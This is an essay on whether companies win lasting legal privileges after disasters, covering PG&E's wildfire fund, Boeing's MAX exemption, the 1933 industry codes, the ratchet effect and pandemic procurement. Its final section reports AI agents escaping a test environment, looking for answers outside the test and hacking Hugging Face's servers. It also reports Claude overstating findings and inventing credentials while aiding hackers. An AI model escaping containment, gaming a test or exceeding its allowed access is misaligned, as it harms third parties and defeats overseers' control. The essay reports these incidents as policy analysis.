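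A company must repay the California Wildfire Fund only if it acted unreasonably, and its repayments are capped over three calendar years. The cap is 20 percent of the shareholders' investment in the company's power lines. At the time, that made the cap about $2.1 billion for PG&E and $2.2 billion for Southern California Edison. According to the fund's *Summary of Wildfire Fund Claims Administration Process*, the cap does not apply if the company had no valid safety certificate or showed conscious or wilful disregard for safety.

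If Edison negligently started a fire that led to $10 billion in claims, and its insurance covered the first $1 billion, the fund would pay the other $9 billion and Edison would repay $2.2 billion of that. Customers and the shareholders of all three companies would bear the remaining $6.8 billion through the fund. Under the old rules, Edison's shareholders might have had to pay the whole $9 billion. A second negligent fire within the same three years would not increase what Edison owed the fund.

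In exchange, the state required the companies to spend $5 billion on fire safety without earning their usual profit on it. The governor's advisers valued this concession at about $2.5 billion for customers. To obtain a safety certificate, a company had to have a safety committee on its board, structure executive pay to promote safety, and implement the findings of a safety culture assessment. PG&E could join the fund only if it settled its earlier fire claims and left bankruptcy by 30 June 2020, under a plan that did not, on average, raise costs for customers.

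Supporters argued that these terms were better for victims than more bankruptcies. When a company files for bankruptcy, lawsuits against it stop, and people who lost their homes have to wait to be paid alongside banks and suppliers. NRDC, an environmental group that backed the bill, wrote in *California Enacts Major Utility Wildfire Reforms* that without the reforms, victims would "continue to face uncertainty and delays". Up from the Ashes, a coalition of wildfire victims, also supported the bill.

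The argument is stronger for future victims than for Camp Fire victims, because the fund covers only fires after 12 July 2019. The bill helped earlier victims indirectly by giving PG&E a reason to settle with them before the deadline, though a deadline can also push people into accepting a poor settlement. PG&E, which had caused the fires, set up a trust for the earlier victims with a nominal value of $13.5 billion. Half of it was in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended partly on the company's share price.

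The fund could also benefit customers by protecting the companies' credit ratings. The state's legislative analyst estimated that a fall from A to BB, which is below investment grade, would cost customers $17 billion to $35 billion over ten years in higher financing costs. A smaller fall, to BBB, would cost them $5 billion to $11 billion, roughly what they paid into the fund. So whether the fund was a good bargain for customers depends on how far the ratings would have fallen without it. Two lawyers who represented customers opposed the bill because they thought the new presumption would make it hard to stop companies passing on unreasonable costs.

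In January 2025 the Eaton Fire destroyed much of Altadena, near Los Angeles. Many people suspect that an Edison transmission line started it. The damage runs to tens of billions of dollars, while the fund holds just over $14 billion. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) reports about 1,500 lawsuits against Edison on behalf of some 20,000 people. In response to the fire, the state authorised up to $18 billion more for the fund in 2025, again split between shareholders and customers. According to the California State Assembly, the state also let companies borrow against future bills to cover 2025 fire liabilities beyond what the fund could pay, though shareholders might repay some of the cost.

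The companies have replaced wires and cut back trees near tens of thousands of miles of line, so one fire does not prove that the safety conditions failed. But between 2019 and 2024 the regulator let them charge customers about $40 billion to prevent fires and pay for fire damage. Relief also required companies to give safety enough weight in executive pay, and the state's safety office has found that not all of them do.

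### Boeing's unfinished jets

Congress wrote a safety rule because of Boeing's accidents, then exempted Boeing from it. Two of the company's 737 MAX 8 jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots faced many confusing warnings.

In December 2020 Congress told the FAA to stop certifying new airliners after two years unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which separates urgent warnings from minor ones to help pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737, a 1960s design, was the only Boeing airliner that did not meet the standard. Congress expected Boeing to finish the last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, before the deadline.

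Boeing had fallen behind by mid-September 2022, when the FAA had accepted just under 10 percent of the safety assessments it needed for the MAX 7 and Boeing had not yet submitted six of them (Gates (2022), in *With 2 Max models at risk*). If Boeing missed the deadline, it would have to redesign the warning system, and airlines would probably have to train pilots separately for the new jets. Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said he might cancel the MAX 10 instead.

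Boeing argued that the redesign would make flying less safe because a pilot used to one set of warnings could misread another in an emergency. Airlines such as Southwest and Alaska fly older 737s alongside the MAX, and their pilots move between them. Mike Delaney, Boeing's safety chief, told reporters that no data showed another system to be safer (Claims Journal, *No Data to Support Changing Boeing 737 MAX 10 Cockpit Alerting*, 2022).

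Families of people killed in the Ethiopian crash replied that "zero data supports the bogus commonality argument" in a letter quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Senator Cantwell and Democrats Reject Boeing Families' Plea*. They listed seven crashes in which confusing alerts had played a part, including the two MAX crashes. They also objected that safety would be "frozen in time" if companies could defeat engineering data by pointing out that some people were comfortable with the old ways.

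Neither side had a direct comparison between a mixed fleet and one that shared the old cockpit. The seven crashes show that older warning systems can confuse pilots, but they don't show how many mistakes pilots would make when switching between two systems. Still, the families' objection seems right to me in substance, because Boeing's argument would rule out almost any cockpit improvement for as long as airlines fly older 737s.

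The FAA had exempted the MAX 8 and MAX 9 from the alerting standard when it first certified them. An independent report for the agency by the research organisation MITRE called that exemption "a critical link" in the events that led to the crashes, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022). MITRE reasoned that a new warning system would have required extra pilot training anyway, so Boeing would have had no reason to play down MCAS to avoid such training. MITRE also doubted Boeing's earlier estimate that compliance would cost more than $10 billion, which is enough to develop an entirely new aircraft. A former Boeing insider and a former FAA insider proposed an upgrade that would probably have cost at least $1 billion.

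Congress granted the exemption in late December 2022, as part of a $1.7 trillion spending bill that members had to accept or reject as a whole. The text, which appears alongside *Pilot training requirements* in the U.S. Code, exempts any aircraft whose maker had applied for certification before 27 December 2020, which covered both of Boeing's unfinished jets without naming them. Senator Roger Wicker had earlier proposed moving the deadline to September 2024. The final version had no end date, so it still covered both jets when the FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026).

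The exemption came with conditions that Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed. Every MAX must eventually have two improvements that Boeing developed for the MAX 10, and Boeing must pay for them. One is software that checks the sensors at moments such as take-off and blocks or replaces false readings. The other is a switch that silences the stick shaker, a stall warning that violently vibrates the controls and distracted the pilots on both crash flights. From October 2027 the FAA may not clear a newly built MAX without these improvements, and from October 2029 nobody may fly a MAX without them.

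These conditions cost Boeing little extra, because Canadian and European regulators had already said they would require the same changes (AviationPros' *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged*), but they ensured that American passengers would benefit too. The software deals directly with the fault behind both crashes. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), an engineer says it would have caught every sensor failure the company found in several million flight records. But a modern alerting system would also help pilots with unforeseen faults, and the exemption lets the jets fly without that broader protection for as long as they are in service.

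### Why a company at fault can win relief

Few people sympathized with Boeing and PG&E after their disasters, but many depended on them. Boeing's two main unions wrote to Congress in support of relief, one of them warning of "devastating impacts on thousands of workers". Southwest had ordered 234 of the MAX 7, and its pilots also asked for relief, although the pilots' union at American Airlines opposed it. Millions of homes had no power supplier other than PG&E, and the people whose homes it had burned were now among its creditors. In Yandle's terms, the workers and victims were the Baptists, and they drew far more sympathy than the companies did.

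Mattel had much less of this leverage. If it had collapsed in 2007, parents would have bought other toys. A company gains leverage when customers can't easily replace it, and when punishing it would also hurt innocent people.

Calhoun used that leverage openly when he spoke of cancelling the MAX 10. He probably would not have carried out the threat, since Boeing had nearly finished developing the jet and had already sold several hundred. PG&E was already bankrupt, so it did not need to make a threat.

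People's dependence on a company is a good reason to protect them, but a much weaker reason to protect its shareholders. PG&E kept supplying electricity while it was bankrupt, apart from deliberate shutoffs to prevent fires. AB 1054 also contained a narrower remedy, a smaller fund that would have lent the companies money to pay victims promptly without changing the test for charging customers. The companies preferred the larger fund, with its cap and its presumption of good conduct. The smaller fund might not have satisfied lenders, but it would have dealt with the delay in paying victims, which was the most appealing argument for the bill.

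A company that urgently needs relief cannot easily refuse conditions. California used this leverage to obtain $5 billion of safety work on terms the companies would not have offered. Congress obtained less from Boeing, perhaps because the deadline put as much pressure on legislators who feared job losses as on the company.

### The industry codes of 1933

During the Great Depression, the argument from dependence applied to most of the economy. The Depression was an economic crisis rather than a safety incident, but it led to probably the broadest antitrust waiver in American history. That makes it a useful comparison for the waiver AI companies requested in 2026.

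Many people in 1933 blamed the Depression on too much competition. They thought companies cut prices to survive, then cut wages and jobs to offset the lower prices, which left workers with less to spend. Business leaders had already proposed a remedy. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, called for trade associations to coordinate production and prices under federal supervision.

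The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry draw up a "code of fair competition", which became binding once the president approved it. A code had to set minimum wages and maximum hours and recognise workers' right to bargain collectively. In return, companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. The Act also barred codes from promoting monopolies, but didn't specify how to reconcile this with the antitrust exemption.

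By 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80 percent of private employment outside farming, according to *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Cole and Ohanian, 2004). Most codes limited competition in some way, usually through minimum prices. Some required a company to announce a price cut and then wait before making it, which gave competitors time to persuade it not to.

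The Supreme Court struck down the code system on 27 May 1935, in a case brought against a Brooklyn poultry business. It held that Congress had given too much of its lawmaking power to the president and had tried to regulate local trade outside federal authority. Some of the collusion continued. In the following year, the interior secretary received identical bids from steel companies on 257 occasions, and the government announced that it would not prosecute.

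Output per adult was 39 percent below its long-run trend in 1933 and still 27 percent below it in 1939, although banks had stabilised and productivity had recovered. The economists Cole and Ohanian built a model of an economy in which some industries could collude if they paid high wages, and compared it with a competitive version. In the model, higher prices reduce sales and higher wages reduce hiring. Cole and Ohanian concluded that allowing collusion in return for high wages explained about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and the trend.

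That figure covers the years to 1939 and includes the effects of the 1935 law that strengthened unions and of weak antitrust enforcement after the Court's ruling, as well as those of the codes. Papadimitriou and Hannsgen (2009), in *The New New Deal Fracas*, also object to the comparison with a competitive economy, because American industry was not very competitive before 1933. In 1927, U.S. Steel alone made over 53 percent of the country's steel rails. They add that employers widely ignored the labour rules, so the codes may have raised wages less than the model assumes.

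Economists also disagree about whether higher prices were harmful at all in 1933. Prices had been falling and short-term interest rates were close to zero. When people expect goods to be cheaper later, they put off spending, and with rates near zero the central bank cannot cut them further to encourage it. A policy that makes people expect rising prices can then increase spending. Using this reasoning, Eggertsson (2012) finds in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* that the policies raised output.

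The estimate of 60 percent therefore depends heavily on the model behind it. The codes' effect on competition is less disputed. Even Papadimitriou and Hannsgen accept that the codes stifled it in many markets. Eggertsson's defence also applies only when prices are falling and interest rates are near zero, so it would not justify letting companies fix prices in an emergency where goods are scarce.

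### Waivers under supervision

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and medicines. Distributors could see only their own orders and stocks, so they risked sending too much to one city and too little to another. Sharing that information would help, but competitors who discuss supplies and customers can easily end up fixing prices or dividing the market.

In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, instead of the months such reviews often take. On 4 April the department told five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it did not intend to challenge their work with federal agencies to find and deliver supplies. The companies had agreed not to use the cooperation to raise prices or reduce output. In July the department sent a similar letter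 allowing six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, to share information about factory capacity for antibody treatments, but not about prices.

These letters gave much less protection than the codes had. Each stated only how the department intended to treat the conduct the companies had described. The department could change its position, and states and private parties could still sue. A company that used the project as cover for fixing prices would have had no protection.

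The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection with closer supervision. It allows the government to sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors when there is a threat to national defence, a term the law defines broadly enough to include some civil emergencies. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A participant sued under antitrust law can use the agreement as a defence if it proves that it acted within the agreement's terms. The defence fails if the participant's purpose was to break antitrust law.

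The test for less anticompetitive alternatives is similar to testing whether a privilege goes beyond what safety requires, and someone other than the companies has to apply it. Under the 1933 Act, by contrast, the industries wrote most of the rules themselves, and a new agency had to review hundreds of codes in two years.

But close supervision takes time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's voluntary agreement on pandemic supplies took effect on 17 August 2020, more than four months after the distributors received their letter.

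## Do emergency privileges last, and who receives them?

The voluntary agreement on pandemic supplies would expire after five years unless the government renewed it, but Boeing's exemption has no end date. Economists have long asked whether emergency measures outlast the emergency, though they have mostly studied government powers rather than company privileges. Their best-known theory is the ratchet effect, which holds that powers gained in a crisis tend to shrink afterwards, but not to their former level. The economic historian Robert Higgs developed it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which traces the growth of the US federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression.

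### The five stages of a ratchet

*Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs* (Lanke, 2014) quotes Higgs's description of a crisis in five stages. In normal times, government grows at a steady rate. In a crisis it expands suddenly, stays at its new size for a while, then shrinks part of the way back. Growth then resumes at roughly the old rate, but from a higher level.

Measuring the ratchet requires comparing the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one. Suppose an index of that size stands at 100 and would normally grow by 2 percent a year. A crisis pushes the index up to 180, and after five years it has fallen back to 130. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet is about 20 points, not the full 30-point rise since before the crisis. If the index then grows by 2 percent a year, government stays about 18 percent bigger than it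 would have been. If it grows by 1 percent a year instead, the gap closes in about 17 years, and the crisis had only a temporary effect.

Higgs asked why a crisis widens a government's authority, since a government at war could raise taxes and pay market prices for the extra soldiers and steel it needs. In the twentieth century, governments instead conscripted soldiers, fixed prices and decided which factories got scarce materials. His explanation is that voters can easily add up their taxes, but not the cost of a controlled price or a conscript's lost wages. An anxious public also wants quick action, which gives officials more freedom to choose the method.

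One of his examples is a threatened national rail strike in 1916. Congress prevented it by imposing an eight-hour day, which raised wages at the railway companies' expense. A dissenting Supreme Court justice said that Congress might have paid the workers from public money instead.

The same reasoning applies to privileges granted to companies. A liability cap or an antitrust waiver costs the Treasury almost nothing when the government grants it, so it is a convenient way to help a company without asking taxpayers for money. Higgs suspected that such a bargain lay behind the industry codes of 1933, with unions accepting monopoly power for industrialists in return for bargaining rights.

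When a crisis ends, government agencies and the groups they serve resist cuts. Higgs accepted this explanation for why government only partly retreats, but thought it left out judges and voters, who also became more tolerant of intervention. He put more weight on ideology, meaning people's beliefs about what government ought to do. Citizens who live through wartime controls find that elections still take place and that many of the warnings were exaggerated. Some prosper under the controls, and officials get better at running them, while hardly anyone learns how to do the same job through the market.

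Ideology can also prevent the expansion in the first place. In the depression of the 1890s, President Cleveland's government took no interest in work relief or propping up farm prices, because the dominant view was that these were not the federal government's business. It did intervene vigorously in labour disturbances in Chicago, because keeping order was considered a federal responsibility.

Some emergency powers remain in law after a crisis but are hard to see until the next one. In 1917 Congress let the president restrict dealings in gold and foreign currency as a war measure. President Roosevelt used that law in March 1933 to close the country's banks. Measuring the size of government in the 1920s would not have revealed this power, because it was unused.

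### Overlapping crises and nuclear weapons

Higgs's diagram shows one crisis at a time, but real emergencies often overlap. *The Nuclear Ratchet* (Coyne and Hall, 2025) extends the model to several crises that together enlarge the government, and uses it to explain the American nuclear arsenal. The United States began building the bomb out of fear of Nazi Germany, which surrendered before the bomb was ready. Higgs's original model predicts a partial retreat after the war. But the Soviet Union became the next threat, and after it tested its own bomb in 1949, the American arsenal grew enormously. By then, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had written wartime secrecy into peacetime law.

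Coyne and Hall also try to explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and why it began to reduce its arsenal in the mid-1960s, long before the Cold War ended. They emphasise ideology as a constraint on government, and moral revulsion at nuclear war probably did restrain American presidents. But if ideology can explain both growth and decline, the theory will fit almost any outcome unless someone measures ideology separately. There were also practical reasons to retire warheads, such as more accurate missiles.

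*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes a related model by Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm, based on US-China relations since the 1970s. In this model, when one country's government expands its power, it creates a crisis for the other country, whose government expands its own power in response. Neither country then gets the calm period in which governments normally give up some of their powers, so the ratchet effect is stronger and lasts longer.

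### Do crises enlarge government?

Higgs relied on the history of one country, while Bologna and Young (2014), in *Crises and Government*, tested the idea on 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. They estimated how the size and scope of government changed over five- and ten-year periods around financial crises, and whether countries that spent more years in crisis changed more between 1970 and 2010. Government tended to shrink with banking crises and to grow with crises over a government's foreign debt. Other types of crisis were associated with little change.

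The findings differ between versions of *Crises and government*. In the 2016 journal article, most of the effects are statistically insignificant. The more reliable result is that regulation decreases over the ten years after an inflation or currency crisis. The 2018 book chapter reports that currency crises are associated with an increase in the size of government over five years and a larger increase over ten.

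A spending increase that is still growing after ten years fits the pattern of a ratchet. It also doesn't contradict the finding on regulation, because a government can spend more while regulating less. But results that change this much between versions are weak evidence for a general law in either direction.

The results may be mixed partly because governments with different beliefs respond differently. In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) studied 69 countries between 1975 and 2015, taking account of each government's economic ideology. After a crisis of economic growth, government size and regulation increased more under left-wing governments. Bjørnskov and Rode also found some evidence that crisis measures tend to become permanent, whichever party governs next. Later governments seem able to reverse them, but on average they do not clearly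 do so.

This is probably the best statistical support for Higgs, because it concerns what happens after the first response. An earlier version, *And Yet It Grows* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2016), covered 68 countries up to 2010 and was less cautious. It reported "clear evidence" of ratchets in every policy area and found that centrist as well as left-wing governments intervened more.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* applies the idea of a ratchet to American states during the Covid-19 pandemic. Regulatory restrictions grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021, mostly in Democratic states. These figures show an expansion but not a ratchet, because they end in 2021, while the pandemic was still going on, and a ratchet depends on what governments keep afterwards.

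### Crises that loosen the rules

Milton Friedman hoped, and Naomi Klein feared, that crises would help free-market reformers. Higgs expected nearly the opposite. *The Needle in the Haystack* (Duval, Furceri and Miethe, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, supports Friedman and Klein on this point for advanced economies. It identifies when, between 1970 and 2013, 26 countries made major reforms to competition in network industries such as electricity, to job protection for permanent and for temporary workers, and to unemployment benefits.

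Liberalising reforms were more likely when unemployment was high or the economy was in recession or crisis. A ten-percentage-point rise in unemployment raised the chance of a major reform of permanent workers' job protection by about five percentage points, an increase roughly twice the average chance. Right-leaning governments reformed this area more, but government ideology made no reliable difference in other areas.

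Earlier studies disagreed partly because each included a few possible causes of reform and left out the rest. With 20 possible causes, a researcher can pick from more than a million combinations (2^20) and may choose one that supports their own theory. Duval and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging results across many combinations.

Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, reached a different conclusion from data on 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. They used scores for seven areas, including trade, banking and foreign investment, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a freer market. For each area they estimated

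*Y* = *a* + *b* × *PostCrisis* + country effect + year effect + error

*Y* is a country's score in a given year. *PostCrisis* is 1 in the year a financial crisis begins and the four years after it, and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the year effect removes worldwide trends. *b* is the change in score after a crisis, provided that scores in countries with and without a crisis would otherwise have moved in parallel.

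In democracies, the estimated change in scores (*b*) was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all seven areas. In autocracies, scores fell by 0.064 for securities markets, 0.072 for foreign trade payments, 0.077 for banking and 0.080 for the movement of capital across borders. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats who fear losing power restrict markets to please established business interests.

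That comes close to exploiting a crisis for private gain, but the bargain is an inference. They observed that protests and regime changes became more likely after crises in autocracies, but did not observe rulers trading protection for support. More than half of the yearly observations also fall within five years of the start of a crisis, which limits the calm years available for comparison.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Three of the four kinds of reform that Duval and colleagues examined concern workers, and Gokmen and colleagues had no scores for labour markets. High unemployment also differs from a bank run or a default. Galasso studied 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1975 and 2008, and found that governments deregulated product markets after crises but regulated financial markets more. The effect of a crisis therefore seems to depend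 heavily on the type of crisis and the industry.

In *What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms?*, Agnello, Castro and colleagues (2014) used data on 60 countries between 1980 and 2005 and found that foreign-debt crises were the main trigger of financial and banking reforms. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that crises do not advance such reforms in democracies and reverse them in autocracies.

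### Choosing the trend line

Showing that a crisis made government bigger requires estimating how big it would have been otherwise. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild Depression, yet still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan replied on the economics website Econlib (2014) that Sweden had not escaped the crisis. During the Second World War, the government's share of Sweden's national output rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States.

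Cowen answered that this contradicted Higgs, because the war had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Caplan said that the trend had changed in the 1930s and that some of the wartime increase had remained. A reader in the same discussion asked how anyone knew where the steeper trend line should start, since spending had risen around 1930, fallen back and risen again.

The reader's question raises a serious problem for the whole theory. In the example where the index fell back to 130, there is no ratchet if government would have grown by about 5.4 percent a year without the crisis instead of 2 percent. Nobody can observe that growth rate, so the choice of starting year can determine whether a ratchet appears.

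Higgs thought such arguments missed the point. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complained that economists had treated his theory as one about spending, when he was at least as interested in authority, institutions and beliefs. His example was Americans who served in government during the Second World War and took the contacts and attitudes they acquired there back to their law offices and classrooms. This is a fair answer to critics who look only at budgets, but it makes the theory harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure these effects.

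Another economist, Warren Samuels, objected to Higgs's premises, arguing that Higgs relies on an ideological picture of law and the economy, misunderstands how far command and control already extends, and neglects other explanations. In his view, no market exists apart from government, because the law always determines who owns what and who must pay for harm. If so, a crisis may change whom the law favours without changing how much government there is.

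### What measures of government miss

Samuels's objection matters here because private privileges concern whom the law favours. The statistical studies measure the size or scope of government, not private privileges, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether companies gain lasting advantages from a crisis. California's cap on what an electricity company must repay after a negligent fire would barely affect a measure of government spending. An index of market freedom might count an exemption like Boeing's as deregulation, although the rule still binds other manufacturers' new designs.

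Two other papers that Hall and Yonk introduce are more relevant. Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March studied Operation Warp Speed, the US government's partnership with six vaccine developers during the pandemic. They see a possible ratchet in the government's continued funding of Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency had ended and demand had dropped sharply. But people were still catching the disease, so the spending alone doesn't show that the companies kept an unjustified privilege. Mikayla Novak describes how people combine self-interest with moral argument to keep rents that a crisis created, much as Yandle's bootleggers benefited from the Baptists. She doesn't say how often this happens.

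The historical cases are more direct evidence, and their durations vary widely. Established airlines kept their protected routes for 40 years, the industry codes of 1933 lasted less than two years, and the vaccine-ingredient clause lasted less than three months. The airlines had a regulator that could keep refusing newcomers, whereas the vaccine clause had few defenders once people noticed it. An expiry date can also shorten a privilege by making its holder ask for it again. These cases are not a random sample, and there are too few of them to estimate how long such privileges typically last.

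### Large firms in wartime

Even a short-lived privilege can be valuable if it decides who gets paid during the emergency. In the Second World War, the US military had more than 18,000 prime contractors, according to a passage from Higgs that Lanke quotes. A hundred of them got two-thirds of the business, and General Motors alone got 8 percent. At the military's insistence, the government also suspended antitrust prosecutions until the war ended.

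Higgs attributed the concentration of contracts to practical needs rather than a grand conspiracy. The military wanted reliable goods quickly and cared little about price. Large firms had the factories and managers to supply them, and officials found it easier to deal with a few contractors than with many. So the concentration alone is not evidence of favouritism. Suspending the antitrust cases needs a separate justification, because a company can build tanks quickly without being free to collude.

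### Britain's high-priority lane

British public bodies must normally encourage open competition when they buy goods, as the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) explains. In spring 2020, the government used emergency rules to buy protective equipment for health workers without competition. Thousands of companies offered to supply the equipment. Officials put offers that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials into a high-priority lane.

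Companies in the high-priority lane for PPE suppliers were 14 times more likely to win a contract than other suppliers, according to Civil Service World's *PPE suppliers referred by ministers and civil servants marked 'high priority'*. The Independent's *Hundreds of firms fast-tracked for lucrative Covid contracts after tips from ministers* reports that 47 of 493 referred companies won contracts, a success rate of 9.5 percent. Together, these figures imply a success rate of about 0.7 percent for other suppliers.

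At least 144 of the referrals came from ministers' private offices. The auditors found no evidence that ministers took part in purchasing decisions, but the records were poor. Nobody had identified the source of more than half of the referrals, and by the time of the audit the government had published only 55 percent of the 1,644 larger contracts awarded by the end of July. The head of the National Audit Office said in *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* that officials had not consistently met the standards of transparency and documentation that public trust requires.

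The UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week's NAO report* defended the lane as a way to quickly assess the more credible offers, such as those from large companies with established contacts. It said every offer went through the same eight-step check of quality, price and other matters.

This defence relies on a selection effect, a difference between two groups that existed before anyone treated them differently. Suppose 70 percent of the referred companies could deliver, only 5 percent of the others could, and officials gave contracts to the same proportion of capable companies in both groups. Referred companies would then be 14 times more likely to win even if the lane had given them no help. These percentages are invented, but they show why the success rates alone can't establish favouritism.

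Using the same checks for everyone does not make the priority lane fair, because officials may buy all they need from offers in the lane before they read equally good ones outside it. In January 2022, the High Court ruled on a challenge by two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, to contracts with several suppliers. The judge found the lane unlawful because officials had given some offers priority without an objective reason, which broke the duty to treat suppliers equally.

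But she also found that the two companies from the lane whose contracts were at issue would very likely have won them anyway, given what they were offering. The ruling therefore partly supports both explanations, since the lane gave referred companies an unfair advantage that at least some of them probably didn't need. Measuring the lane's overall effect would require comparing referred and unreferred offers of the same product, in similar quantities, at similar prices and on similar dates.

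### Banks that lobbied

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government put capital into hundreds of banks through the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The economists Benjamin Blau, Tyler Brough and Diana Thomas (2013) found that banks that had lobbied or had political connections were more likely than other banks to receive rescue funds. They also received more money and received it sooner.

Comparing each bank's political activity with what it obtained gives better evidence than an industry's total spending on lobbying. But selection could account for some of the association. Large banks lobby more than small ones, and their failure would do more damage, which is a separate reason to rescue them. In October 2008 the Treasury pressed nine of the largest to accept capital whether they wanted it or not. A bank that expects trouble may also lobby more and later need more help.

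Comparing banks of similar size and financial health removes part of this problem, but some differences are hard for an outsider to measure. A bank whose staff know Washington well will probably lobby more, and will also know sooner how to apply for a new programme and whom to call. Lobbying would then be partly a sign of the bank's advantage and not its only cause, though a small bank without such staff would be worse off either way.

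## What have AI companies asked for after safety incidents?

No AI company has yet obtained anything as valuable as the airlines' protected routes or Boeing's exemption. But two incidents since late 2025 show what the companies ask for, how they justify it and who objects.

### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic said it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only at a few decision points.

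Senator Chris Murphy responded with alarm and called for AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies to get open-source models, which anyone can download and run, regulated out of existence.

LeCun had some grounds for doubting the evidence. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. But Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings and given the hackers invented login details, which a company trying only to frighten people would probably have left out.

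The charge of regulatory capture is weaker. Anthropic's report recommended that defenders use AI, that developers improve their safeguards and that companies share information about threats, none of which is a privilege. The hackers had also used Anthropic's own closed model, which made the case an awkward argument for restricting open ones. LeCun had a stake too, because Meta had released its main models openly. A frightening report can help a company win special treatment later, but there was no request for it in November 2025.

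### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents looked for the answers outside the test.

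According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No OpenAI customer data was involved. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

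The incident hurt OpenAI mainly by delaying its work. The company paused part of the training of its newest models for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Companies at fault usually blame outsiders in a framing contest, as Mattel did, but OpenAI mostly did not. It admitted that it had not applied the safeguards used for its customers' models, and that one of its teams had seen some of the behaviour in late May. It said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and predicted that other developers' models would soon be as capable.

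If the cause was a lapse at OpenAI, then OpenAI should fix it, but if any developer's agents might do the same, there is a case for rules that bind every developer. Anthropic soon supplied evidence for the second explanation when it disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests. The test environment had been left connected to the internet after what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with a testing partner (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

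Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to make a request. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, along with publication of the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI, the company at fault, would have provided the computing power, and the law would have stayed the same.

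### OpenAI and California's SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked for more regulation. SB 53, a California law from September 2025, requires AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. They must also report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in most cases and within 24 hours if lives are at risk.

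OpenAI asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor new models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, and by strengthening cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. In a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI warned about the cost of complying with state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

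Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees. He added that the protections might be needed anyway.

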